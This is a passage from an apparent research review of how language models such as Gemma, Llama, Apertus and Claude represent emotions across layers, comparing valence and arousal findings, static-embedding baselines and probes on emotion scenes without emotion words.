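In Gemma-4-E4B, with stories the model wrote itself, the correlation between the first component and human valence ratings is already 0.51 at layer 2 of 42. It falls to 0.32 at layer 9, rises to 0.83 at layer 16, and drops to 0.14 at layer 17. With stories written by Apertus-8B, Gemma's correlation stays below 0.5 until it jumps from 0.06 to 0.79 at layer 13, and it also drops sharply after layer 16. In Apertus-8B, the correlation is below 0.11 from layer 2 to layer 17 of 32 with both sets of stories. It passes 0.5 at layer 20 with Apertus's own stories and at layer 21 with Gemma's, and stays high after that.

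At the other extreme, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found a strong valence dimension at layer 4 of 32 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, and took the activation at each comment's last token, with the average for neutral comments as the baseline. At layer 4, the first principal component of the 27 emotion vectors has a correlation of 0.89 with valence, and the correlation stays above 0.80 in most of the middle layers. No single component has a correlation with arousal above 0.54.

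The 0.89 is not directly comparable with the 0.81 for Claude, because Sun and colleagues used Llama's own valence ratings, asking it to rate each of the 27 labels from extremely unpleasant to extremely pleasant. This probably matters little for valence, since directions they fitted to human ratings point almost the same way as those fitted to Llama's. The small number of emotions may matter more, because 27 broad categories leave out many of the fine distinctions that compete with valence for the first component in a list of 171.

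Averaging over a whole text makes early structure easier to find, because the average already includes the static embeddings of the words. Sun and colleagues used the last token instead of an average, so attention must have brought at least some of the valence there by layer 4. This is the clearest sign that a network gathers affective information early, although some Reddit comments end in an emotional word or emoji.

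The grouping in the early layers may still mostly reflect the pleasantness of individual words. Sun and colleagues projected the model's representations of 44,728 isolated English words onto their valence direction, and the correlation with human ratings peaked at 0.71 at layer 6. The highest correlation for arousal was 0.23.

Choi and Weber also used GoEmotions, but they measured separability, using the accuracy of their pairwise probes. Accuracy peaks at layer 20 of 42 (48 percent of depth) in Gemma-2-9B and at layer 27 of 32 (84 percent) in Mistral-7B. They describe a general rise towards the middle and a slight drop at the end, but Mistral's peak is well past the middle. Gemma's profile is fairly flat, with average accuracy above 0.9 in all layers, while Mistral's ranges from about 0.55 to 0.89.

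Choi and Weber then compared a two-dimensional map of the emotions at each layer with human ratings of valence and arousal. The match was better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and in 17 of Mistral's 32, including all of the last 14 but only 3 of the first 18. They kept only the comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, 19 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Mistral. These are probably the most clear-cut examples, so emotions may be harder to separate in ordinary comments.

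### The two pairs in the final layer

Of these researchers, only Zhang and Zhong report the same two pairs as Wang and colleagues, anger with disgust and fear with sadness. Their maps of two Qwen3 models from Alibaba and two Llama 3 models from Meta also show a third group, joy with surprise, and neutral texts lie in the centre. Anger and disgust are almost inseparable in all four models. The two arrangements agree only partly, because happiness and surprise stand apart in Wang and colleagues' plots.

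Agreement between different model families and different kinds of text supports the pairs. But the maps come from classifier outputs at the final layer, so they don't show at which layer the pairs first form. The texts are also a concern, because Qwen3-32B both labelled them and wrote many of them. Only 23 percent of the fear texts and 38 percent of the disgust texts are original Reddit comments. Qwen3-32B produced the rest by rewriting neutral comments to express a given emotion or by inventing new ones. Any confusion of anger with disgust in that model could therefore affect the texts as well as their labels.

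Zhang and Zhong measured classifier accuracy at several depths in two models. Accuracy rises steeply in the first quarter of the network and changes less after that. At half depth it is 72 percent in Qwen3-4B and 78 percent in Llama 3.2-3B, and at three-quarters depth it is 80 percent in Qwen and 77 percent in Llama. But accuracy could improve steadily whether or not the relative positions of the emotions change.

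None of the depth profiles tracks the pairs anger and disgust, or sadness and fear, from layer to layer. Hollowell has released his vectors, so researchers could fill this gap for the Gemma 2 models by ranking the neighbours of anger and sadness at each depth.

### Why the depths disagree

The table below gives the earliest depth at which each group of researchers found an arrangement, or the depth of the peak if they reported only that. For van der Ben and colleagues, the table uses an arbitrary correlation threshold of 0.5.

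| Study | Model | Text | Measure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Prompts that name an emotion | Two pairs visible in a plot | Layer 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stories by Claude | Similarity table stable across layers | "Early-middle" layers |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 2B | Stories by Claude | Similarity table settles | Layer 7 of 26 (27%) |
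| Hollowell | Gemma 2 9B | Stories by Claude | Similarity table settles | Layers 9–10 of 42 (21–24%) |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | Stories by Claude | Similarity table settles | Layer 23 of 46 (50%) |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Stories by Gemma | First component matches human valence | Layer 2 of 42 (5%) |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Stories by Apertus | First component matches human valence | Layer 13 of 42 (31%) |
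| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Both sets of stories | First component matches human valence | Layers 20–21 of 32 (63–66%) |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | Reddit comments | First component matches the model's own valence ratings | By layer 4 of 32 (13%) |
| Choi and Weber | Gemma-2-9B | Reddit comments | Separability of pairs of emotions | Peak at layer 20 of 42 (48%) |
| Choi and Weber | Mistral-7B | Reddit comments | Separability of pairs of emotions | Peak at layer 27 of 32 (84%) |
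| Zhang and Zhong | Four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models | Reddit comments and synthetic texts | Two pairs in maps of classifier outputs | Final layer, the only one mapped |

Some of the spread comes from real differences between models. Hollowell used the same stories and calculations for all six models, yet the arrangement settles at 21 percent of depth in one and 50 percent in another. Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B also have opposite valence profiles, whichever set of stories is used.

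The layer at which emotion structure appears also depends on the measure. In Gemma 2 9B, emotion names are readable from layer 0, the table of similarities between emotions settles at layer 9 or 10, and emotions are easiest to separate at layer 20. These results are compatible because each describes something different, but quoting only one could suggest that the structure appears immediately, early or in the middle layers.

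Correlating only the first principal component with valence can be especially misleading. Suppose that emotions differ in valence, with a variance of 3, and in an unrelated property, with a variance of 2. The first component is then valence. If the unrelated property's variance rises to 4 in the next layer, that property becomes the first component, and the correlation with valence drops to about zero, even though the emotions differ in valence as much as before.

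Something like this probably happened in Gemma-4-E4B. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the whole arrangement of the 171 emotions between layers, using a measure that ignores rotation and equals 1 for identical arrangements. It was at least 0.73 for every pair of layers, including pairs on either side of the sudden drop in valence. They infer that the information about valence is still there after the drop. On this reading, the "early peak" reflects a change in which difference among the emotions is largest, not a loss of affective structure.

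Apertus-8B raises a similar doubt about the early layers. With the stories by Gemma, the first component's correlation with valence is 0.089 or 0.090 at every layer from 2 to 9. Such a steady value suggests that something fixed dominates the first component in these layers, perhaps a few coordinates with very large values. A weaker valence dimension could still exist, but this measure would miss it because it uses only the first component. Hollowell's results for arousal show how much a single component can miss. At layer 26 of Gemma 2 27B, the second component alone correlates with arousal at 0.41, but the best combination of the second and third reaches 0.71.

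The choice of stories moved the first appearance of valence in Gemma-4-E4B from layer 2 to layer 13, and it affected arousal even more clearly. With stories by Apertus-8B, neither model's second component correlates with arousal above 0.21 at any layer. With stories by Gemma-4-E4B, the maximum correlation is 0.45 in Apertus-8B and 0.43 in Gemma-4-E4B. Because the correlation rose in both models, the cause is probably the text and not a match between a model and its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal, but they haven't tested this.

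Their corpus is also much smaller than Anthropic's, with nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200. Random error in each emotion's average shrinks with the square root of the number of stories, so if stories vary equally in both corpora, the error is more than eleven times as large in theirs. Topic is also less well controlled, because each emotion's nine stories can cover at most nine of the corpus's 100 topics. Different emotions therefore come with different topics, and comparing emotions partly means comparing topics. This could explain some of the erratic jumps between neighbouring layers.

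The choice between two adjacent layers can change whether arousal seems to strengthen with model size. The point two thirds of the way through Gemma 2 2B falls between layers 17 and 18. At layer 17, the base model's arousal correlation is 0.50, well below the 27B model's 0.67. At layer 18 it is 0.66, and the difference nearly disappears. Hollowell had registered layer 18 in advance as a check and treats the effect of size on arousal as unproven.

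Studies differ in which tokens they average, which baseline they subtract, whether they remove neutral components, and which human ratings they use, and these differences add up. Hollowell cites work by Jeong (2026) in which differences in implementation reduced the correlation between studies to 0.02 or 0.03, practically no agreement. Depth profiles from different pipelines may therefore differ even when the networks are alike.

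## How much of the arrangement is already in the word embeddings

In Gemma 2 27B, the arrangement of emotions before any layer has run is almost as close to the final arrangement as the one 22 layers later. At the start the model has only its static embeddings, so word statistics could explain much of the arrangement.

### How word use could bring two emotions together

A model learns its static embeddings by predicting text, so words that fit the same sentences tend to get similar vectors. "She was ___ at the way he had treated them" works with "furious" and with "disgusted", but not with "gloomy". If many sentences are like this one, "furious" and "disgusted" will get similar vectors even if the model has no representation of feelings.

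Older static embeddings contain information about valence. Hollowell cites Hollis and Westbury (2016), who studied a skip-gram model, a small network that learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. One of the leading principal components of its vectors correlates with human ratings of valence, but none correlates with arousal. Hollowell also cites Hollis, Westbury and Lefsrud (2017), who recovered human ratings of affect from such vectors.

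But opposites share contexts too. Both "happy" and "sad" fit in "I was so ___ when she left". If shared contexts were all that mattered, the embeddings of these two words would be close together, and pleasant emotions would be hard to separate from unpleasant ones.

This difficulty mostly disappears if we look at the vocabulary of whole texts instead of the sentences around one word. A story about happiness is more likely to contain "laughed" and a story about sadness "sobbed", even though "happy" and "sad" can fill the same place in a sentence. So two emotions can have similar word statistics either because their names are used in similar ways or because texts about them share vocabulary. The prompts in the experiment of Wang and colleagues contain the names, so how the names are used matters there, whereas Hollowell's stories avoid them and the shared vocabulary matters instead.

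Evidence for either route would show that a model can get the arrangement by adding up words, without working out what a sentence means. The arrangement could still have something to do with affect. People choose their words partly by how pleasant or agitating a situation is, so word statistics contain some information about human emotion.

### Emotion vectors without running the model

Hollowell tested how far the static embeddings get by themselves. The baseline uses the same 205,200 stories as the emotion vectors at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and repeats the same calculation, with static embeddings in place of activations:

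1. Look up the static embedding of every token in every story.
2. Average the embeddings in each story from the 50th token onward.
3. Average the results for each emotion, and subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
4. Clean the vectors as at layer 31, but with neutral components calculated from the static embeddings of 500 neutral dialogues.

No layer runs at any point, so the order of the words after the 50th token has no effect. Without step 4, the vector for an emotion e is

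v(e) = Σ f(e, w) E(w)

The sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. E(w) is the static embedding of w, and f(e, w) is w's share of the tokens in stories about e minus its share in the average story. If "trembled" made up 0.3 percent of the tokens in stories about fear and 0.1 percent in the average story, it would add 0.002 times its embedding to the fear vector.

Hollowell compared the result with the vectors at layer 31:

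| Measure | Static embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the table of cosines at layer 31 | 0.882 | 1 |
| First component and human valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and human arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| Cosine of "compassionate" and "empathetic" | 0.954 | 0.965 |

Squaring the correlations shows that valence accounts for about 23 percent of the variation along the first component before any layer runs, and about 52 percent at layer 31. The layers therefore more than double the share already present in the word embeddings.

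The static embeddings also partly reproduce the ten clusters found at layer 31. Hollowell compared clusterings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical clusters. The clusters from the embeddings score 0.48 against those at layer 31. Pairs of clustering runs at layer 31 with different random starting points score 0.69 on average and 0.47 in the worst case, so the embedding clusters match the layer 31 clusters about as well as the two least similar runs match each other.

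Arousal seems to be the exception, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to compute it rather than get it from the embeddings. That conclusion may be too strong, because the baseline measures arousal only on the second principal component. At layer 31, a fit that combines several components reaches a correlation of 0.89 with arousal ratings, compared with 0.67 for the second component alone. Running the same fit on the static embeddings, and testing it on emotions left out of the fit, would show whether arousal is missing there or just spread across other components. The cleaning in step 4 also removes some of the arousal information, since the correlation is 0.28 without it.

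### The same baseline in six models

Hollowell later repeated the baseline in all six Gemma 2 models. In each model, the static embeddings correlate with human valence at 0.48 to 0.51. The arousal correlations are between 0.13 and 0.18, and none is statistically significant. Between the embeddings and two thirds of the way through the layers, the valence correlation rises by 0.21 to 0.29 and the arousal correlation by 0.24 to 0.49.

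The choice of human ratings makes little difference to this contrast. With four other sets of ratings, some of which cover most of the 171 emotions, the valence correlation at the embeddings stays between 0.44 and 0.54 and the arousal correlation between 0.00 and 0.22. Hollowell suggests that valence might lie in the words and arousal in the situations they describe, but says that these tests can't establish whether this is true.

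The cleaning step matters a lot in the smaller models. Without it, the valence correlation is only 0.03 to 0.07 in the 2B and 9B models, compared with 0.38 in the 27B models. According to Hollowell, this is because general properties of the tokens dominate the first component in the smaller models until the cleaning removes them. The cleaning lowers the correlation for arousal in all six models, so it doesn't simply inflate every correlation with human ratings.

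Hollowell also tested whether different models' embeddings arrange the emotions alike. As in the deeper layers, he used one model's vectors to predict another's for held-out emotions, covering all 30 combinations of source and target model. Every predicted vector was closest to the target model's own vector for that emotion. Typical cosines between predicted and actual vectors were 0.94 to 0.96, slightly lower than the 0.97 to 0.98 found two thirds of the way through the models.

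This is weaker evidence of a shared structure of affect than it may seem. All six models processed the same stories, split into the same tokens, so the weights f(e, w) in the formula are identical and only the embeddings differ. Google also trained all six on related data. Matching also relies on much more than valence and arousal. When Hollowell removed the first two principal components from the vectors of the smallest and largest base models, two thirds of the way through the layers, 96.5 percent of the emotions still matched.

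### Which words carry the arrangement

Claude had to write the stories without the emotion's name or any direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and surroundings. Much of the arrangement must therefore come from the words that convey the emotion indirectly.

The stories may still contain some emotion words. Hollowell's check of 300 stories covered only each emotion's own name and its obvious variants, so it would have missed "dread" in a story about being afraid, or the name of another emotion. These words are an unlikely explanation, though, because simple word counts still matched about 88 percent of the emotions after he deleted all single-word emotion names.

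Words for bodily reactions probably account for much of the arrangement. Hollowell searched ordinary documents for the 20 passages that most strongly activate each of 16 fear-related vectors at layer 31. These 320 passages peak at only 72 different places, and the vectors for "frightened" and "scared" share 19 of their 20. He says the whole group behaves like "a single racing-heart detector". If authors describe many kinds of fear with the same racing heart, the averaged embeddings for those kinds will also be similar.

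The stories may exaggerate this overlap because Claude wrote all of them. A language model asked to write 1,200 stories about one emotion, without naming it, probably reuses stock gestures. Human authors might vary their vocabulary more, which would weaken the link between an emotion and particular words. Hollowell proposes repeating the study with stories by another model or by people. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embedding model might uncover a similar structure in their own stories, and the baseline supports this.

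### What a similarity of 0.88 leaves open

A score of 0.88 sounds nearly perfect, but two broad dimensions would be enough to reach about that level. Suppose we kept only the first two principal components at layer 31 and threw the rest away. If we compare emotions by dot products (cosines without the division by length), the score of the reduced table against the full one is

√((λ₁² + λ₂²) / Σλᵢ²)

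where λᵢ is the share of the variance on component i. In Gemma 2 27B, λ₁ is 0.267 and λ₂ is 0.134. Hollowell's figure for how widely the variance spreads implies that the squared shares of all components add up to about 0.119. The score is then 0.87, although the reduced table contains nothing about how emotions differ on any other dimension. The matching of held-out emotions suggests that static embeddings do capture finer distinctions, but the score of 0.88 alone doesn't establish it.

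A single pair of emotions hardly affects the score. The same figures imply that a typical cosine at layer 31 has a magnitude of about a third, if the vectors have equal lengths. If two tables with cosines of that size were identical except that anger and disgust had a cosine of 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other, their similarity would still be 0.9997. Only 6 of the 14,535 pairs are among anger, disgust, sadness and fear, so the embeddings could place these four quite differently relative to one another than layer 31 does and still score 0.88.

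Hollowell doesn't report how close these four emotions are to one another in the embedding baseline. The three pairs with published cosines are all near-synonyms. Stories about being afraid and being scared are probably almost interchangeable, so almost any method would give them similar vectors. Their cosines don't show whether disgust is closer to anger than fear is. Hollowell has released the embedding-based vectors for all 171 emotions, so the six missing cosines can be calculated without running the model.

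Even at layer 31, Gemma's clusters don't support the two pairs. "Disgusted" is in a cluster with "afraid", "horrified" and "disturbed", while "angry" is in another with "furious" and "hostile". "Sad" is in a third, with "gloomy" and "lonely". Clusters are crude evidence, because "disgusted" could lie near the border with anger, and many words change cluster when the algorithm starts from a different point. But the score of 0.88 measures how well word embeddings predict an arrangement that may not contain the pairs, so we can't assume it applies to Wang and colleagues' plots.

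Their experiment needs a baseline of its own, and a very simple one would do, since the six prompts for an event differ only in the emotion's name. Suppose that each name is a single token and that the prompt has T tokens. Averaging the static embeddings and subtracting the average over the six emotions then leaves, for anger,

(E(anger) − average of E over the six names) / T

Dividing by T doesn't change any cosines, so the baseline is six vectors from Llama's embedding table. If "disgust" is the nearest neighbour of "anger", and "fear" of "sadness", these embeddings alone could account for the pairs that appear at layer 12. If not, the layers must have added something, although what they added could still be knowledge about how people use those words.

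Another test, which needs no model, is to count the words that two emotions share. The NRC Emotion Lexicon records which of eight emotions people associate with an English word. For anger and disgust, the test is the number of shared words divided by the number expected if the two lists were independent. In a lexicon of 10,000 words with 1,000 for each emotion, chance would produce 100 shared words, so 400 would give a ratio of 4. Any two unpleasant emotions probably share many words, so the ratio for anger and disgust would also have to exceed the ratios for anger with fear and anger with sadness to suggest a link specific to that pair.

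In a collection such as GoEmotions, readers may often mark the same Reddit comment as both angry and disgusted. That would show that they perceive the two emotions together, but not that comments with only one of the labels use similar words.

### Whether the layers pass the arrangement on or compute it again

Layers 0 to 11 have an average similarity of 0.887 to layer 31, barely higher than the static embeddings' 0.882. Hollowell infers that the first twenty or so layers preserve a structure that was already in the embedding table. But Hollowell doesn't directly report how similar the embeddings are to the early layers. Two arrangements can be equally similar to a third and still differ from each other, and with these scores the similarity could in principle be as low as 0.56. The inference is still plausible, because the embeddings stay in the residual stream unless a layer cancels them.

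The role of the embeddings in later layers is less clear. The average length of the residual stream grows from about 940 after the first layer to about 19,400 at layer 31, so the original embeddings may be only a small part of the activations by then. The layers could have amplified differences between emotions that were already in the embeddings, or they could have produced a similar arrangement separately, using context.

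Hollowell proposes two measurements that would help decide between these possibilities. One is the cosine between the valence direction in the static embeddings and the valence direction at two thirds of depth. The other is the share of the later variance between emotions that lies along the earlier direction. Low values would mean the layers had developed a new representation of valence. High values would show that the two directions agree, but not that the later one depends on the earlier one. Testing for dependence would require changing the activations along the early direction and measuring the effect on later layers.

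Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the emotion vectors in Claude track the meaning of a prompt instead of surface patterns in its words or numbers. In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers varied only the number of milligrams, from safe doses to dangerous ones. The activation of the vectors just before the assistant's reply changed with the dose. A number has the same static embedding whether it refers to milligrams or miles, so the danger of the dose isn't in the embedding, and the layers must have combined the number with its context.

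The dose experiment tests what activates a vector. It rules out a model that only adds up words, but word statistics could still explain how the vectors are arranged. A network could place fear and panic close together because of shared vocabulary and still use context to determine when either applies.

### What an untrained network would add

The embedding baseline mixes two things that a control with random weights could separate. By the formula above, the dot product of the vectors for emotions e and g is

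v(e) · v(g) = Σ Σ f(e, w) f(g, u) E(w) · E(u)

with w and u each running over all tokens. Some of the terms pair a token with itself. They are large if both emotions' stories use the same words unusually often. The other terms pair different tokens, such as "trembled" and "shook", and they contribute if the model has learned similar embeddings for these tokens.

In an untrained model, the embeddings are random vectors. Two random vectors with 4,608 coordinates are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.015 in either direction. If they also have equal lengths, the terms for different tokens nearly cancel out and the dot product is approximately proportional to

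Σ f(e, w) f(g, w)

which measures only how much vocabulary the two sets of stories share. An untrained embedding table would therefore still arrange the emotions, and it would do so by word overlap alone. If it also came close to 0.88, the arrangement would be largely a property of the stories, and a model would need no training to show it. If it scored much lower, the similarities that the model has learned between different words would deserve the credit.

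Hollowell's word-count test is close to this control, since random embeddings approximately reproduce the similarities between word counts. But he used the counts to match emotions across topics, so the test doesn't show how well the counts predict human valence or the similarities at layer 31. His other controls, which use random directions or shuffled emotion labels, show that the results aren't due to chance, but they don't separate the effect of training from the effect of the stories.

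Such a control would also change how to interpret the matching across the six models. Two tables of random embeddings would produce nearly the same arrangement from the same stories, because the word counts would not change. They might match most of the held-out emotions even though neither contains anything learned. Hollowell proposes a different check, which is to repeat the baseline with the embedding table of an unrelated model such as Moonshot AI's Kimi. That would show whether the result is specific to Gemma's embeddings, but another trained table would still combine shared vocabulary with learned similarities.

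Another version of the control would keep Gemma's trained embeddings and randomize only the layers. The embeddings would stay in the residual stream, so random early layers might also preserve much of the arrangement. If they scored close to the trained layers' 0.887, the early arrangement would not be evidence that the trained layers process emotion. If the trained layers scored clearly higher, the difference would measure what they have learned to add.

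## Texts without emotion words, and words whose meaning depends on context

Keeman studied texts without emotion words, where the groups would disappear if a model grouped emotional texts only by those words. Sofroniew and colleagues kept the words of a prompt nearly constant and changed what they meant. If a model only added up the tone of individual words, a word would have the same effect in any context.

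### Scenes that show an emotion without naming it

Keeman uses 96 scenes, 12 for each of eight emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. These are the strongest forms of the basic emotions in the psychologist Robert Plutchik's scheme, so rage stands for anger, loathing for disgust, grief for sadness and terror for fear. In the grief scene with the table set for two, a standard sentiment tool would pick up only "cold", which describes the coffee.

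Each emotion covers three topics, with four scenes per topic. Grief follows a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship, so a probe that detected only deaths would miss most of the grief scenes. Keeman also wrote 96 neutral counterparts on the same topics. *AIPsy-Affect*, where Keeman later expanded the collection, gives an example in which a father discovers that his brother has emptied the daughter's college fund. That is the rage scene. In the neutral version, the same father looks through the same papers and finds that the fund has grown by four percent. For comparison, Keeman took 80 texts with emotion words, ten per emotion, from the crowdsourced collection crowd-enVENT.

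The six models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Every prompt includes two solved examples of naming an emotion before the text. Keeman recorded the activation at the colon after the word "Answer", where the model is about to name the emotion.

### Detecting emotion and telling emotions apart

Keeman trained two probes at every layer, one to separate emotional scenes from neutral ones and one to tell the eight emotions apart. The scores are AUROC values. For a single label, AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random text with the label above a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The table gives the layer where detection of emotional scenes reaches its ceiling and the best scores for telling the eight emotions apart.

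| Model | Detection reaches its ceiling | Eight emotions, texts with emotion words | Eight emotions, scenes without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Layer 6 of 16 (38%) | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Layer 4 of 16 (25%) | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 4 of 32 (13%) | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Layer 3 of 32 (9%) | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 5 of 42 (12%) | 1.000 | 0.989 |
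| Gemma-2-9B-it | Layer 4 of 42 (10%) | 1.000 | 0.987 |

All six models detect emotional text essentially perfectly, even when it contains no emotion words. Telling the emotions apart is harder without those words, by about 5 to 7 percent in the small Llama models and 1 to 2 percent in the larger ones. Keeman concludes that the models perform two separable computations, an early one that detects that a text is emotional and a later one that identifies which emotion it conveys.

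The difference in depth is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Keeman measures the two depths differently. Keeman reports the first layer to reach the ceiling for detection, but the highest-scoring layer for the eight emotions. The highest-scoring layer will usually come later even if both abilities develop together. On texts with emotion words, it falls anywhere from 52 to 100 percent of depth, but its score is always 0.999 or 1.000, so its position means little.

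The tasks also differ in difficulty. The detection probe has two labels with 96 texts each, while the other probe has eight labels with 12 scenes each. A single representation that gradually improved with depth would therefore support detection first and finer distinctions later. Keeman's patching experiments, in which activations from one text replace those from another, test more directly whether there are two computations.

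We also can't attribute the whole loss of 1 to 7 percent to the missing emotion words. The texts with emotion words come from many authors, and nobody balanced their topics across emotions. If most of the fear texts were about accidents, a probe could score well by recognising accidents. Keeman's scenes control topic better, which makes this harder and may explain some of the loss. Adding a phrase like "she was devastated" to the existing scenes and rerunning the probes would isolate the effect of the emotion words.

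### The prompt and the vivid neutral texts

The two solved examples in the prompt contain emotion words and are labelled "joy" and "sadness". Keeman found that much of the attention from the final colon goes to these labels. The examples are the same for every text, so they can't reveal which emotion a scene conveys, but they could still make the model more likely to detect emotion. When Keeman removed the examples as a control for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, detection stayed perfect, and the score for the eight emotions was 0.938, compared with 0.934 when they were included.

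This control covers one model and removes only the examples. If the prompt still asked for an emotion, the results come from a model preparing to answer that question, which may differ from a model that is only reading. Gemma received Hollowell's stories as plain text, so they come closer to ordinary reading.

Keeman also tested whether the detection probe responds to vivid writing, since the emotional scenes have more sensory detail than the neutral ones. Keeman wrote 24 detailed texts with no emotional content, on subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. At layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes. The highest for any of the 24 was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat.

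But layer 10 is 63 percent of the way through this model, and detection is already perfect at layer 4. Closer to the input, the probe separates vividness from emotion less well. The vivid texts average 0.32 at layer 0, where some exceed 0.5, and the average is below 0.17 by layer 7. So the control supports the claim that the model distinguishes emotion from vivid description by the middle of the network, but it gives weaker evidence that the model does so in the first quarter.

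The vivid texts also contain no interactions between people and nothing that could matter to someone. So a probe that responded to human stakes in general, not specifically to emotion, would pass this test too.

### Moving a probe from one set of texts to the other

If a model represents grief in the same way whether a text names it or only shows it, a probe trained on one kind of text should work on the other. Keeman tested this in both directions with the probes for eight emotions.

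| Model | Trained with emotion words, tested without | Trained without emotion words, tested with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.943 | 0.958 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.921 | 0.956 |

All the scores are far above chance, so the two kinds of text must share some directions in the activations. This is the study's best evidence that the probes detect more than emotion words, because a probe that detected only those words would fail on scenes without them.

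Probes trained on the scenes transfer better than probes trained on texts with emotion words. Keeman takes this to mean that the scenes produce a purer emotion signal. But texts with emotion words are also easier to classify, and that alone would give higher scores in the right-hand column. A fairer measure is how far a transferred probe scores below one trained on the kind of text it is tested on. In the base Gemma model, the transferred probe scores 0.046 lower on the scenes and 0.042 lower on the texts with emotion words, which is nearly the same. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the drops are 0.124 and 0.075. By this measure, the imbalance Keeman describes is clear in the small models but slight in most of the larger ones.

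### What the remaining words give away

Keeman's study doesn't establish its claim that the detection of emotional significance is not "a byproduct of lexical statistics". Keeman checked the scenes against lists of about 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, plus short lists of positive and negative words, and nearly all the scenes contained no listed emotion word. But such lists don't cover words like "urn", which suggest an emotion without naming it.

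A comparison with a classifier trained on the averaged static embeddings of the same scenes would settle this, but Keeman doesn't run one. The closest result in the paper is the layer-0 score for the vivid neutral texts, which Keeman interprets as the score of a classifier that uses only which words occur. But the static embedding of the final colon is the same for every text. Since the scores differ, what the paper calls layer 0 must already contain information from the rest of the text. It may be the output of the first layer.

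In the larger collection in *AIPsy-Affect*, individual words provide some information about whether a text is emotional. The collection has 192 emotional scenes and 192 neutral counterparts, which Keeman scored with VADER, a tool that mostly adds up ratings for individual words. The published statistics imply that VADER rates a random emotional text as more negative than a random neutral one about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Keeman attributes the difference to words describing the situation, such as "died" and "death", which each occur eight times. VADER's scores don't identify the particular emotion, since the median is negative for amazement and slightly positive for rage. But VADER's ratings were fixed in advance, whereas a classifier trained on the scenes could learn which words go with which emotion.

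Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, trained such classifiers on a different set of texts, 709 stories about 12 emotions, using three older sets of static word vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText). Another researcher had generated the stories by giving Sofroniew and colleagues' instructions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Stories that named an emotion were discarded. Barenholtz averaged the word vectors in each story and tested the classifiers on topics absent from their training data, where their AUROC was 0.84 to 0.88.

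They also assigned 41 to 51 percent of the stories to the correct emotion out of 12, compared with 8 percent for uniform guessing. So about half the texts can be misclassified even when the AUROC is 0.88. Keeman reports AUROC rather than accuracy for the scenes, so the drop of a few percent may correspond to a larger increase in mistakes.

Barenholtz also built a classifier from the names of the emotions alone, with no training stories. On stories that avoid those names, it reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. This is a version of Keeman's transfer test without a language model. Words like "grief" and "urn" occur in similar texts and have similar vectors, so what a classifier learns from one can carry over to the other. Keeman's larger models transfer better, at 0.92 to 0.94, but the texts and the number of emotions are different, so the gap doesn't measure how much the layers contribute.

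Real comments from Reddit give a similar result. Barenholtz removed every GoEmotions comment that contained one of the dataset's emotion labels, a synonym or a related form, using a list of 244 words. This removed about a quarter of the comments and lowered the AUROC by only about one point, from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81. By this count, most GoEmotions comments don't name their emotions, although Keeman lists GoEmotions among the collections that do. Keeman's objection is therefore less serious for the studies by Sun and colleagues and by Choi and Weber, which used these comments. The small drop also shows that removing emotion words leaves most of the word-level evidence in place.

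Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, compared how well emotions can be predicted from a text's word counts and from a model's layers. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model in which Wang and colleagues saw their pairs, and 4,000 short descriptions of personal situations with ten emotion labels. A classifier based on word counts, with more weight on rare words, chose the right emotion 54.6 percent of the time. The best probe, at layer 11 of 28, was right 63.6 percent of the time. Chance is 10 percent, so the word-count classifier achieves about five sixths of the probe's advantage over guessing. It is helped by the fact that some of the descriptions contain emotion words such as "scared".

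The layers probably matter more in Keeman's scenes, which have no emotion words and have closely matched neutral versions. Barenholtz's results on a related task support this. Averaged word vectors separated sentences about pain from matched controls with scores of 0.85 to 0.88, while a study of 25 language models had reported 0.91 to 1.00 on the same sentences. The word vectors did worst at telling pain from intense positive experiences, scoring 0.66 to 0.71. Averaged word vectors probably couldn't match Keeman's perfect detection, but measuring the gap would require running them on the 96 scenes.

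### Grouping by wording more than by emotion

Keeman's silhouette scores show how strongly the texts group. If a is a text's average distance to the rest of its own group, and b its average distance to the nearest other group, the silhouette of the text is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the grouping is the average over all texts. If a text is 9.5 from its own group on average and 10 from the nearest other group, its silhouette is 0.05.

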